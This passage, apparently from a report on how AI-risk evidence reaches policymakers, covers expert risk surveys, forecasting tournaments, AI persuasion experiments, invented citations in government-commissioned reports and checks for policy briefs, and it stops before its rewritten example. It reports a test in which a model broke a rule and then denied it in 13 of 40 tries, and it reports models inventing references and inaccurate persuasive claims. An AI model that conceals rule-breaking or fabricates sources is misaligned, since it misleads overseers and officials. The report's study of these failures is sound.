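Katja Grace, who leads the best-known survey of AI researchers, defends it in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) on similar grounds. "Policy decisions are big bets on guesses about the future, implicitly", she writes, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She also argues that the survey is useful even if the guesses are inaccurate, because people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey showed that this was false.

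### What a survey's headline figure depends on

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). All respondents estimated the probability that advanced AI would have "extremely bad" long-run effects, and most then answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction.

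| Outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

An advocate could truthfully cite this survey's mean of 19%, and a sceptic its median of 5%. The median describes a typical researcher and does not depend on how high the highest answers go, while a minority of very worried researchers pulls the mean far above it. The mean would be the right figure for a cost-benefit calculation if every respondent were equally likely to be right, but nobody knows whether they are.

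The wording also made the answers inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end or disempower humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Yet the group that read about loss of control gave higher answers on average, and the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Wording mattered even more for dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the date for the same chance that machines could do every occupation was 2116.

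Only 15% of the invited researchers took part. Half of the participants put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5% or more. In the worst case, everyone who did not take part would have given a lower figure, and only about 7.5% of those invited would put the chance that high. AI Impacts gives good reasons to doubt that nonparticipants differed this much. The invitation did not mention risk, about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and the median was also 5% among researchers who had hardly thought about the subject. The response rate was well above the 4% in a later survey of similar size.

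Who is asked can matter more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% from the audience at a Harvard event, who were asked a question adapted from the survey. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, and they answered more than two years after the survey, when AI had advanced a great deal.

Two studies show how much risk estimates depend on the definition of a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the next five years. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about a slow scenario,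 in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| Source | Outcome | By | Experts' figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | AI with dangerous capabilities causes over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid (medians) |
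| Forecasting Research Institute | The same | 2100 | 2% if slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |

A brief could describe the first three rows as experts' estimates of "AI catastrophe", though the figures run from 0.08% to 21.5%. Experts could agree with one another and still give most of that range, because a $100 billion loss is far smaller than the death of 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief and warn that small changes in their definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. Their 95% confidence interval for the 21.5% figure, 16.9% to 26.4%, covers how much the average might shift with a different group of similar experts. It does not measure how far the experts might be from the truth.

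Even careful researchers can misdescribe such a figure. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Its question had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that rapid progress best described events. A panellist could be almost certain that progress would be slow and still expect 23% of colleagues to judge it differently. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute corrected its report after critics pointed out the error.

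### What forecasting tournaments add

A forecasting tournament lets participants see one another's reasons, and organisers can eventually score the answers. In 2022 the institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions, and had them spend months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The experts' final median was still about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 0.25% to 12%.

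The most troubling result came from a separate survey of the public, in which several hundred people first gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance of extinction by AI. After seeing the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, they gave a median of one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. In a follow-up without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest odds on the list, but they may have meant only that the risk was very small. Karger described the survey to Rodriguez and Harris in 2024, when his team had not yet tried the same test on experts or superforecasters. AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers would react so strongly, because the researchers who had thought most about the subject gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than the others' estimates.

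When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate.

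These scores support part of each side's case. The defenders of numbers are right that forecasts about AI can be wrong in ways anyone can check. But forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about extinction, so policymakers cannot use it to decide whose extinction estimate to trust. The superforecasters also did worse on AI progress, which weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's secondary claim that anyone who does use these estimates should prefer the superforecasters'.

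Numerical estimates can clarify a disagreement even when they may be wrong. In a later project, the institute asked 22 people with opposing views to work out why they disagreed. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics 0.12%. Asked how particular events by 2030 would change these estimates, participants expected even the most informative event to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point on average. For a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, however, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of their disagreement was about timing, which would have been hard to discover if the groups had only called the risk "serious" or "remote".

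In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reached a compatible conclusion without using probabilities. They used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. Opponents disagreed about what would happen next and what would cause it, but seldom about present facts.

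### How much evidence to demand before acting

If the dispute is mainly about the future, governments may wait a long time for present facts to settle it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that policy needs evidence but argues that too high a standard leads governments to neglect certain risks. Some harms are easier to measure than others, familiar harms leave more data than new ones, and AI companies control much of the relevant information. The paper also points out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

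The estimates from 2026 illustrate the problem. The FBI can add up reported cybercrime losses, but nobody has a comparable total for the concentration of power, which Saeri and colleagues' experts placed among the five most severe risks. A government that acted only on measured harm would deal with cybercrime first, even if the concentration of power were the greater danger, and quantification fixation would lead its officials to do the same. But a harm that is hard to measure is not necessarily large, and a lack of data is not by itself an argument for a costly law.

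Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argue that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence. They favour measures such as testing before release, more disclosure by developers and legal protection for outside researchers who look for flaws. Casper and his co-authors also want early regulation to make risks easier to identify and study. The two papers therefore agree on much of what a government should do first.

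While the evidence is missing, a government should decide what else to do by weighing how much harm each mistake would cause and whether anyone could undo it. A reporting requirement is a fairly light burden, and a legislature can repeal it. A ban on releasing powerful models openly would be a heavy burden on some companies and researchers, so they have a stronger claim to the kind of justification that Narayanan and Kapoor demand. But a catastrophe could not be undone, which is the best reason for accepting weaker evidence when the possible harm is extreme.

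### Which claims can bear a figure

Test results can be stated as exact figures if the model, the task and the date are given with them. For example, METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks that a model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), in April 2026 the longest software tasks that a model could complete with 80% success were ones that take a skilled person about 1.5 hours. Experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a forecast that can be checked against METR's measurements. But neither figure measures danger, and converting hours of coding into a probability of disaster would require a kind of risk model that nobody has.

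Counts can also support numerical claims, provided the claim matches what was counted. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, against $10.3 billion in 2022. An author can therefore write that reported losses doubled, but not that AI doubled them, because the total includes crimes that involved no AI. Counts of AI incidents are similarly limited, because a rise may reflect more harm or only more reporting.

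Forecasters can reasonably give a probability if people will later agree on whether the event happened and if the forecasters have a record on similar questions. Both conditions are hard to meet. In the 2026 survey, experts gave a 50% chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released them. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with a 96% forecast that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams.

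Extinction meets neither condition, so a single percentage would overstate what is known. It is more honest to give a range, such as the AI experts' 0.25% to 12%, as long as the author explains that the range describes disagreement among experts and that the truth may lie outside it.

Experts' ranking of risks can be more reliable than the probabilities they give. Experts in the 2026 survey put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 five times as high with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. If they tend to overestimate small probabilities, both figures may be too high, but they could still be right that faster progress is more dangerous. Some estimates, however, are too close for their ranking to be worth reporting. Experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and 16.6% from competition between developers, but the confidence intervals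 overlap and the two risks had the same average severity.

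## Briefs drafted or summarised by AI models

With a language model, people now need almost no training to state a claim about AI risk in technical form, so technical style is weaker evidence of expertise than it used to be. Given the plain sentence about 13 false answers in 40 tries, a model can produce a paragraph about elicitation protocols and empirical frequencies, with references if asked. The same models can also turn the technical paragraph back into plain words, which helps an official who wants to know what it claims. But if her office relies on a model to summarise or grade what it receives, technical style may influence the model's output too.

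### More facts, less accuracy

The largest study of persuasion by AI models found that they changed people's minds most when they supplied many facts, but that the facts were then less often true. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), since published in *Science*, describes three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant discussed a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation.

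The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, and concentrating on facts and evidence. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points, while those told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.60, the most of any strategy. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points on average.

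Strategies that produced more checkable claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. However, the researchers randomised the strategy, not the number of claims, so a model told to use facts may also have argued differently in other ways. The correlation between claims and persuasion across the strategies was 0.76, but the 95% interval was wide, from 0.05 to 0.99.

Overall, 81% of the models' claims counted as accurate. The share was lower when the most persuasive models concentrated on facts:

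| Model | Accurate claims, told to use facts | Accurate claims, other strategies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The number of inaccurate claims rose more sharply than their share, because the total number of claims rose as well. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. The most persuasive combinations therefore produced between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation.

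The false claims don't seem to have made the models persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. Apparently, a model that makes more factual claims gets more of them wrong, and people are persuaded by the number of claims.

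This nearly shows that a technical feature persuades whatever the evidence, but factual claims are not just presentation, because a true and relevant claim gives the listener a reason to agree. Participants who heard twenty claims, most of them accurate, may have been right to change their views more than those who heard five. If they made a mistake, it was believing the false claims as readily as the accurate ones, and few people could have checked the false claims during a nine-minute conversation.

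The participants were also members of the public discussing political issues, not officials assessing AI risk. They heard from only one persuader, whereas a legislator's office can ask an opponent to respond to a claim. Reading a brief also differs from having a conversation. In two of the experiments, some people read a 200-word message written by a model instead of conversing with one. The conversations were 41% and 52% more persuasive than the messages, which implies that the messages moved opinion by about 7 points.

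The loss of accuracy may also be avoidable. Training open models on the most persuasive earlier conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and did not detectably change how persuasive the models were. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the accuracy rates in the table are a poor guide to the accuracy of current models.

Telling readers that a model wrote a text may do little to make them more careful. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Support rose 1.04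 points less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.89 to 0.80). The AI label called the model an expert, so it may have added authority as well as disclosing the source. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, so the experiment doesn't show whether a label would help readers resist false claims.

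### Invented references in official reports

A reference suggests that somebody did the research and that any reader could look it up. Language models can produce references to work that does not exist, with a plausible title, author and journal. In 2025 and 2026, such references appeared in reports that governments had commissioned or written.

The best-documented case is a review that the consultancy Deloitte completed in Australia in July 2025, of the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. In August the *Australian Financial Review* asked Deloitte about four academic works cited in the report, including two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. Deloitte (2025) told the Department of Finance in a letter that its staff had used AI tools at the end of the project to complete and format citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. It said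 they had checked the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), the chief executive accepted that the firm had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

Deloitte's corrected version of the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) dropped more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, according to Tadros and Karp (2025) in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*. The original also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Deloitte refunded over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, CFO Dive reported. The corrected version also needed correcting, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the review now carries a third version, dated February 2026.

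Deloitte also reissued a companion document, *Statement of Assurance* (2025), with a note that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. If so, the faulty references did not support those findings, and any credibility they added came only from presentation.

That defence is less convincing in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, where Deloitte wrote a 526-page plan for staffing the health service. CTV News reports that one of its false references was to an article on whether recruiting health workers locally is cost-effective. Such an article would matter to anyone setting a recruitment budget, but it doesn't exist. Deloitte acknowledged that citations were wrong (Global News, *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations*), but told The Independent, which had found the errors, that it "firmly stands behind the recommendations"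 (*Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*). Either the advice on recruitment has lost some of its support, or the reference was only there for appearance.

South Africa's government took a stricter view when the same thing happened to its draft national AI policy. It published the draft on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it 16 days later, after it emerged that at least 10% of the academic references were fictitious (DLA Piper, 2026). The news outlet News24 had discovered them (ITWeb, 2026). The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, thought the most plausible explanation was that AI had generated the citations (Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*, 2026). He called the failure more than "a mere technical issue" because it had damaged the draft's credibility (allAfrica's *South Africa*).

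In the United States, doubtful references accompanied a policy that had already taken effect. In August 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the Department of Health and Human Services from applying new rules to grants for preventing teenage pregnancy (Cooper, 2026, *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). HealthDay (2026) reported that, of the seven articles cited in the grant documents, two appeared to be invented and three others were not in the journals named. The judge called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but he inferred the use of AI from the errors, and the department did not comment. It had cut tens of millions of dollars in grants before the plaintiffs sued.

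KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents in June 2026 after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and other organisations denied the report's claims about their use of AI (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*). GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, blamed AI for the errors.

Faulty references don't prove that a model wrote them, since people also miscopy titles and identifiers. *The Guardian* found errors in six citations in a report on age-verification technology that the Australian government had published to support its social media ban for under-16s. The authors admitted using ChatGPT to rework some paragraphs but denied that it had produced any content or citations, according to the Czech magazine Týden's *Ve zprávě k australskému zákazu sítí pro děti jsou vymyšlené citace, asi* (2026).

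These cases offer little evidence that anyone believed a claim because of an invented reference. The Australian parliament had approved the social media ban before the report on age verification came out. The American administration had its own reasons for favouring abstinence programmes, and may have used the citations to justify a decision it had already made. The cases do show that false references can get past both the firms that write official reports and the departments that publish them. Nobody knows how many others have done so, because a false reference is discovered only when someone looks it up.

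### Models as readers

An official who reads only a summary of a report depends on its accuracy, and AI summaries have tended to state findings too broadly. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the originals, even when told to be accurate. The odds of a summary containing a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for those written by people.

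Many of these generalisations are generics, statements about a whole category with no "some" or "most". A summary of the forty trials might read "AI models conceal rule-breaking". A legislator could easily repeat this sentence, which has no jargon or figures, but it makes a much broader claim than the original because it omits the count of 13 out of 40 and the fact that only one model was tested. An author could carefully avoid false precision and still have a summariser remove all precision from the result.

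Models may overstate findings partly because they rate such statements highly. In a later experiment, 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated 18 findings from psychology and medicine on five-point scales. Each finding appeared as a generic ("statins reduce" a risk), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". Averaged over all three forms, and compared with laypeople's ratings, the differences were:

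| Rater | Credibility | How widely the finding applies |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.24 | −0.48 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +1.05 | +0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.69 | +0.53 |

Specialists were the most sceptical, followed by laypeople and then the models. An aide who asks a model instead of a specialist for a second opinion might therefore move further from specialists' views.

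High ratings don't show that a model is susceptible to cues, though, because a model that adds one point to everything still ranks strong and weak briefs correctly. Changing the wording affected the models' credibility ratings about as much as laypeople's. The two groups differed more on scope. The past tense narrowed a finding less in the models' ratings than in laypeople's, so an author who writes "the model broke a rule" to avoid generalising may not get that caution across to a model.

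The two models also differed when asked how best to report a significant result with a medium effect. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, compared with 6% of human participants, while DeepSeek, like most people, usually chose "this study suggests". Since these models differed and are now more than a year old, current ones may not share either tendency.

References can also sway models that grade texts. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen and colleagues added invented references to answers and found that models became more likely to prefer those answers, to varying degrees. An office that used such a model to sort briefs could have favoured those with invented references, the fault that embarrassed Deloitte. Those models are long out of date, and they judged the answers without looking anything up. A model that can search the web can check whether a reference exists.

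Hackenburg and colleagues provide good evidence that models can check facts. They used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a sample that professional fact-checkers also rated, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.84. A closely related model made many false claims when told to persuade, so the task and the access to sources evidently matter as much as the model.

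A correlation of 0.84 still leaves room for mistakes about individual claims, and officials need to know more than whether a claim is accurate. The parameter count in a brief may be correct but irrelevant to the risk. A fact-checker would pass the accurate statement "The model denied breaking a rule in 32.5% of tries" whether or not the brief mentions that there were only forty tries.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether models rate weak evidence more highly when it is presented in technical form. The two-by-two experiment, with plain and technical versions of weak and strong evidence, is expensive to run on legislators, but a researcher could collect thousands of ratings from several models in a day. The texts would have to cover many different claims, because a thousand ratings of one text by one model mostly repeat the same judgement. The results would apply only to the models,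 but where an office uses a model to choose which briefs an aide reads, the model's ratings determine which claims get any attention.

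## Writing and checking an AI policy brief

Authors and checkers can do a lot to keep a policymaker's confidence in a claim in line with its evidence, but researchers have tested only some of the possible steps, mostly on lay readers. Nobody has tested a complete set of rules on officials reading about AI, so good advice has to combine tested steps with others that merely seem reasonable.

### Drafting the claim

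A brief should open with its claim, in words that anyone in the office would understand. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence better known as ICD 203, sets a similar rule for American intelligence analysts, who should put a clear main message up front. Nobody seems to have tested whether putting the main message first improves officials' judgement. There is better evidence for plain wording, at least with lay readers, who were more satisfied with complete explanations in plain words than with circular ones full of jargon.

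A technical term is worth keeping if a plain substitute would lose information. "Zero-day", for example, means a flaw that attackers found before the software's maker could repair it, and a legislator needs to know this to see why installing updates won't help. In a brief about a zero-day attack, "agentic orchestration" usually adds nothing to "AI". A term's definition should go in the same sentence as the term, because readers in the jargon experiments ignored definitions they had to look for. This placement is a reasonable guess that still needs testing.

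For figures, the margin of error shows how many digits the evidence can support. If a model does something in a proportion p of n trials, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

For 13 of 40 tries, the formula gives a margin of error of 14.5 percentage points either way. With 4,000 tries at the same rate, the margin would be 1.5 points, and getting it down to 0.1 points would take about 840,000. An author should therefore write "13 of 40" and leave out "32.5%". Some experimental evidence supports this, because development professionals made better use of a sample size than of an interval. But the formula covers only chance, so it would not have revealed the error in the ransomware figure, which came from deciding which attacks to count.

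Important risks that nobody has measured should get as much space as the measured ones, because readers favour whatever has a number beside it, a bias called quantification fixation. The tested remedy is to put both sides in numbers or both in words. Often an author has a figure for only one side, such as the cost of a rule, and then giving both sides equal space is a reasonable but untested substitute. Inventing a figure for the other side would make the formats match but weaken the evidence.

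### How likely, and how well supported

The statement "an attack is likely" doesn't show how much the author knows. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use a weather forecast to explain the difference between likelihood and confidence. A forecaster says that tomorrow will probably be sunny, and her record shows that such forecasts are right 19 times in 20. That 95% success rate measures how reliable her forecasts are, whereas "probably" is her estimate of the chance of sun.

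Their own subject is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They took a small part of a safety case about AI and hacking, which had seven components, and calculated that a developer would need to be 99.3% confident in each component to be 95% confident in all seven together, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If the developer were only 90% confident in each, the total would fall to 48%. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the argument depends on all of them, as many arguments about AI risk do. An author can respond by making a weaker claim. "This model poses no cyber risk" is very hard to support, but it may be easier to support a claim that damage above some amount has at most a given probability.

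Several fields have standard ways to report both judgements. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses fixed phrases called calibrated language. Medical reviewers use a system called GRADE. The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed NUSAP, a notation for numbers used in policy. The closest equivalent for AI is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce.

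| Standard | How likely is it? | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| ODNI's ICD 203 | Seven bands, in which "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" 80–95% | A confidence level, if the analyst gives one, in a separate sentence |
| IPCC | Fixed phrases, in which "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90% | Five levels of confidence, which combine the evidence with experts' agreement about it |
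| GRADE | No fixed phrases; an estimated effect with an interval | Four levels of certainty, from high to very low |
| NUSAP | No fixed phrases; a number with its unit and spread | A judgement of reliability and a score for how people produced the number |
| Bengio and colleagues on cyberattacks | "Likely" and "very likely", without percentages | Reasons beside each judgement, and a list of evidence gaps |

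The same phrase can mean different things under these standards. An 85% chance is "very likely" to an American intelligence analyst but only "likely" to a climate scientist. A legislator on committees for both subjects would have to remember which scale each document used.

GRADE is the most useful of the five for explaining why evidence is weak. Reviewers start randomised trials at "high" and observational studies at "low". They then lower the rating if the studies have a high risk of bias, disagree with one another, are imprecise, address a somewhat different question, or seem to be missing unpublished results. Reviewers would lower the rating for the test in which a model broke a rule and denied it, because 40 tries give an imprecise result. They would lower it further if the brief made a claim about AI models in general, because the researchers tested only one. An author can give both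 reasons in a brief without using GRADE's labels.

NUSAP stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree, and it works best on a single headline figure. For the ransomware claim, the numeral was 80.83 and the unit was a percentage of attacks by ten groups. The main error was that readers took the figure to cover all ransomware, and filling in the unit alone would have exposed it. The spread ran from about 3% to 100%, depending on which groups counted as using AI. The assessment would be "unreliable", and the pedigree would be poor because the paper had no test for AI use.

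Bengio and colleagues use a layout that the older standards lack. Their table of cyber threats has separate columns for the observed trend, what AI systems can demonstrably do, and how far AI may have contributed to the trend. Phishing rose in 2024 and 2025, and they judge that AI very likely contributed, because the task is well within its abilities and several sources report attackers using it. For stolen data and passwords, they judge that AI's contribution was probably secondary. Copying this layout makes it harder for an author to conclude that AI caused a rise in attacks just because attacks rose and AI can carry them out.

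### What readers make of the scales

A scale helps only if readers understand it as its designers do. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues analysed how members of the public read eight IPCC sentences containing phrases such as "very likely". Although readers had the IPCC's conversion table to hand, only 27% of their best estimates of the probabilities in Britain and 25% in Australia fell within the range the IPCC intended.

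The researchers then built new ranges from American readers' answers. "Very likely", for example, began at 75% instead of 90%. The new ranges captured more of the estimates, but still only 50% of the British ones and 45% of the Australian ones. Their width explains little of the improvement, since they averaged 25 percentage points and the IPCC's averaged about 22.

Professionals did better, but a scale based on other analysts' answers suited them better than their own organisation's. Ho and colleagues asked 27 British intelligence analysts what probabilities fitted each phrase. Their answers matched the British defence intelligence scale 56% of the time, the American one 53%, and a scale built from Canadian analysts' answers 79%. These samples are small, but the analysts had more practice with such phrases than most legislators have.

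In an international study by Budescu and colleagues that Grist reported on, readers also took the IPCC's phrases for high probabilities to mean lower ones than intended, and its phrases for low probabilities to mean higher ones. Putting the numerical range next to the phrase brought their estimates closer to the intended values. Such misreadings matter most for catastrophic risks, where a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 15% and an author who means 1% would support quite different policies.

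The word "unlikely" can also mislead readers. In an experiment reported in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025), people saw a graph of model projections for sea-level rise and chose an outcome that fitted a phrase. For "unlikely", most chose a rise outside the models' range. They did not tend to do this for "a small probability". A brief that calls an AI-assisted attack "unlikely" may therefore lead some readers to think the experts have ruled it out, while "a 5% chance" or "a small chance" should avoid this.

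Confidence levels have caused more confusion than likelihoods. NIU (2024), a paper that researchers at the US National Intelligence University wrote in 2019, describes years of misunderstanding among analysts and the officials who read their work. Agencies used different criteria for "high", "moderate" and "low", and most products seemed to default to "moderate". Sentences that contained both a likelihood and a confidence level particularly confused senior readers. ODNI now requires separate sentences for this reason, but the confusion continued after the change.

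Judgements of probability and confidence are not fully independent, which is part of the difficulty. NIU gives the example of an analyst who writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another and then reports low confidence in that judgement. This makes no sense, because weak evidence can't justify near-certainty. Some analysts wanted to drop confidence levels for this reason. James Painter, who has studied how journalists report climate risk, disagreed in Future Earth's *Medium confusion*. He accepted that readers find confidence harder to grasp than probability, but argued that they need both, especially for improbable events with severe effects.

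The safest course in an AI brief is to put a percentage or range in the sentence itself and to give the reason for any doubt instead of a confidence label. A reader can ask useful questions about "this comes from one company's clients", but "we have low confidence" leaves her to guess why. The experiments on climate phrases support using numbers. The advice to replace confidence labels with reasons is reasonable but doesn't have that experimental support.

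### Checking a draft

A checker should assume that the draft is well written and judge its substance separately from its prose. Five checks cover most of the problems that experiments and past cases have revealed.

| Check | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|
| Remove the jargon and figures, and write down the claim that is left | Not tested |
| Ask the question that the explanation should answer | Tested on lay readers; it removed almost half of the appeal that jargon gave to circular explanations |
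| Trace each number to its first source, definition and denominator | Not tested in an experiment, but it would have caught the ransomware error |
| Convert each number to another format | Partly tested; a calculator that turned total costs into costs per person helped federal employees to compare programmes |
| Ask what would change if the number were wrong by half | Not tested |

Here is an invented paragraph from a brief for the US Congress:

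> Threat actors now leverage agentic LLM orchestration to achieve kill-chain compression, driving a 312.5% surge in AI-enabled intrusions at hospitals. Losses will reach $4.73 billion a year. We assess with high confidence that attacks on this scale are likely to continue. Congress should require hospitals to report intrusions, at a cost of just $38 million a year.

Without the jargon and figures, it claims that attackers use AI, that hospital break-ins involving AI have risen and will be costly, and that hospitals should have to report them. Only the word "driving" implies that AI caused the rise. The checker then asks the author for sources and marks up the draft:

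| Words in the draft | What the checker found | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "agentic LLM orchestration to achieve kill-chain compression" | The kill chain is the series of steps in an attack, so the phrase means only that AI makes attacks faster. How does it get anyone into a hospital's computers? In 24 of 33 cases, attackers used it to write emails that tricked staff into giving away passwords. | Describe the emails |
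| "312.5% surge" | One security company found signs of AI in 8 cases in 2024 and 33 in 2025. It investigated 160 break-ins in the first year and 300 in the second, so the share rose from 5% to 11%. | Give the counts and totals |
| "AI-enabled" | The company counted any sign of AI, even one email, and began to check every case only in July 2025. | Say so |
| "$4.73 billion" | The author multiplied 1,100 break-ins a year by 43% and by $10 million each. The 43% is the share of hospital security managers who told a survey that they expected an attack involving AI. | Delete |
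| "with high confidence that attacks on this scale are likely" | The sentence mixes confidence with likelihood, and nobody could check "this scale". | Make a forecast that someone can check, and give its basis separately |
| "just $38 million" | A hospital association estimated $8,000 a year for each of 4,750 hospitals. | Keep both figures and delete "just" |
| No mention of patients | The author had no figure for harm to patients and left it out. | Add it |

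The denominator affects the interpretation most. Break-ins with no sign of AI also rose 76%, from 152 to 267, perhaps because the company had gained clients. The later start of systematic checks could explain some of the rest. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that a recorded increase in real cyberattacks may come from better detection.

The loss figure fails for a different reason, which is that a survey of what managers expect can't show how many break-ins involve AI. If the author used the company's 11% instead, the result would be 1,100 × 0.11 × $10 million, or $1.21 billion. Even that would overstate the harm AI causes, because some of those attackers would have succeeded without it.

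Halving the loss figure shows how much the recommendation depends on it. If losses are $4.73 billion, the reporting rule would pay for itself by preventing 0.8% of them. At half that amount it would need to prevent 1.6%, and at $1.21 billion about 3.1%. Any of these might be achievable, but the draft has no evidence that reporting prevents any break-ins. The author never looked for an estimate of how much reporting would prevent, which is the most important number.

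A rewritten version might read:

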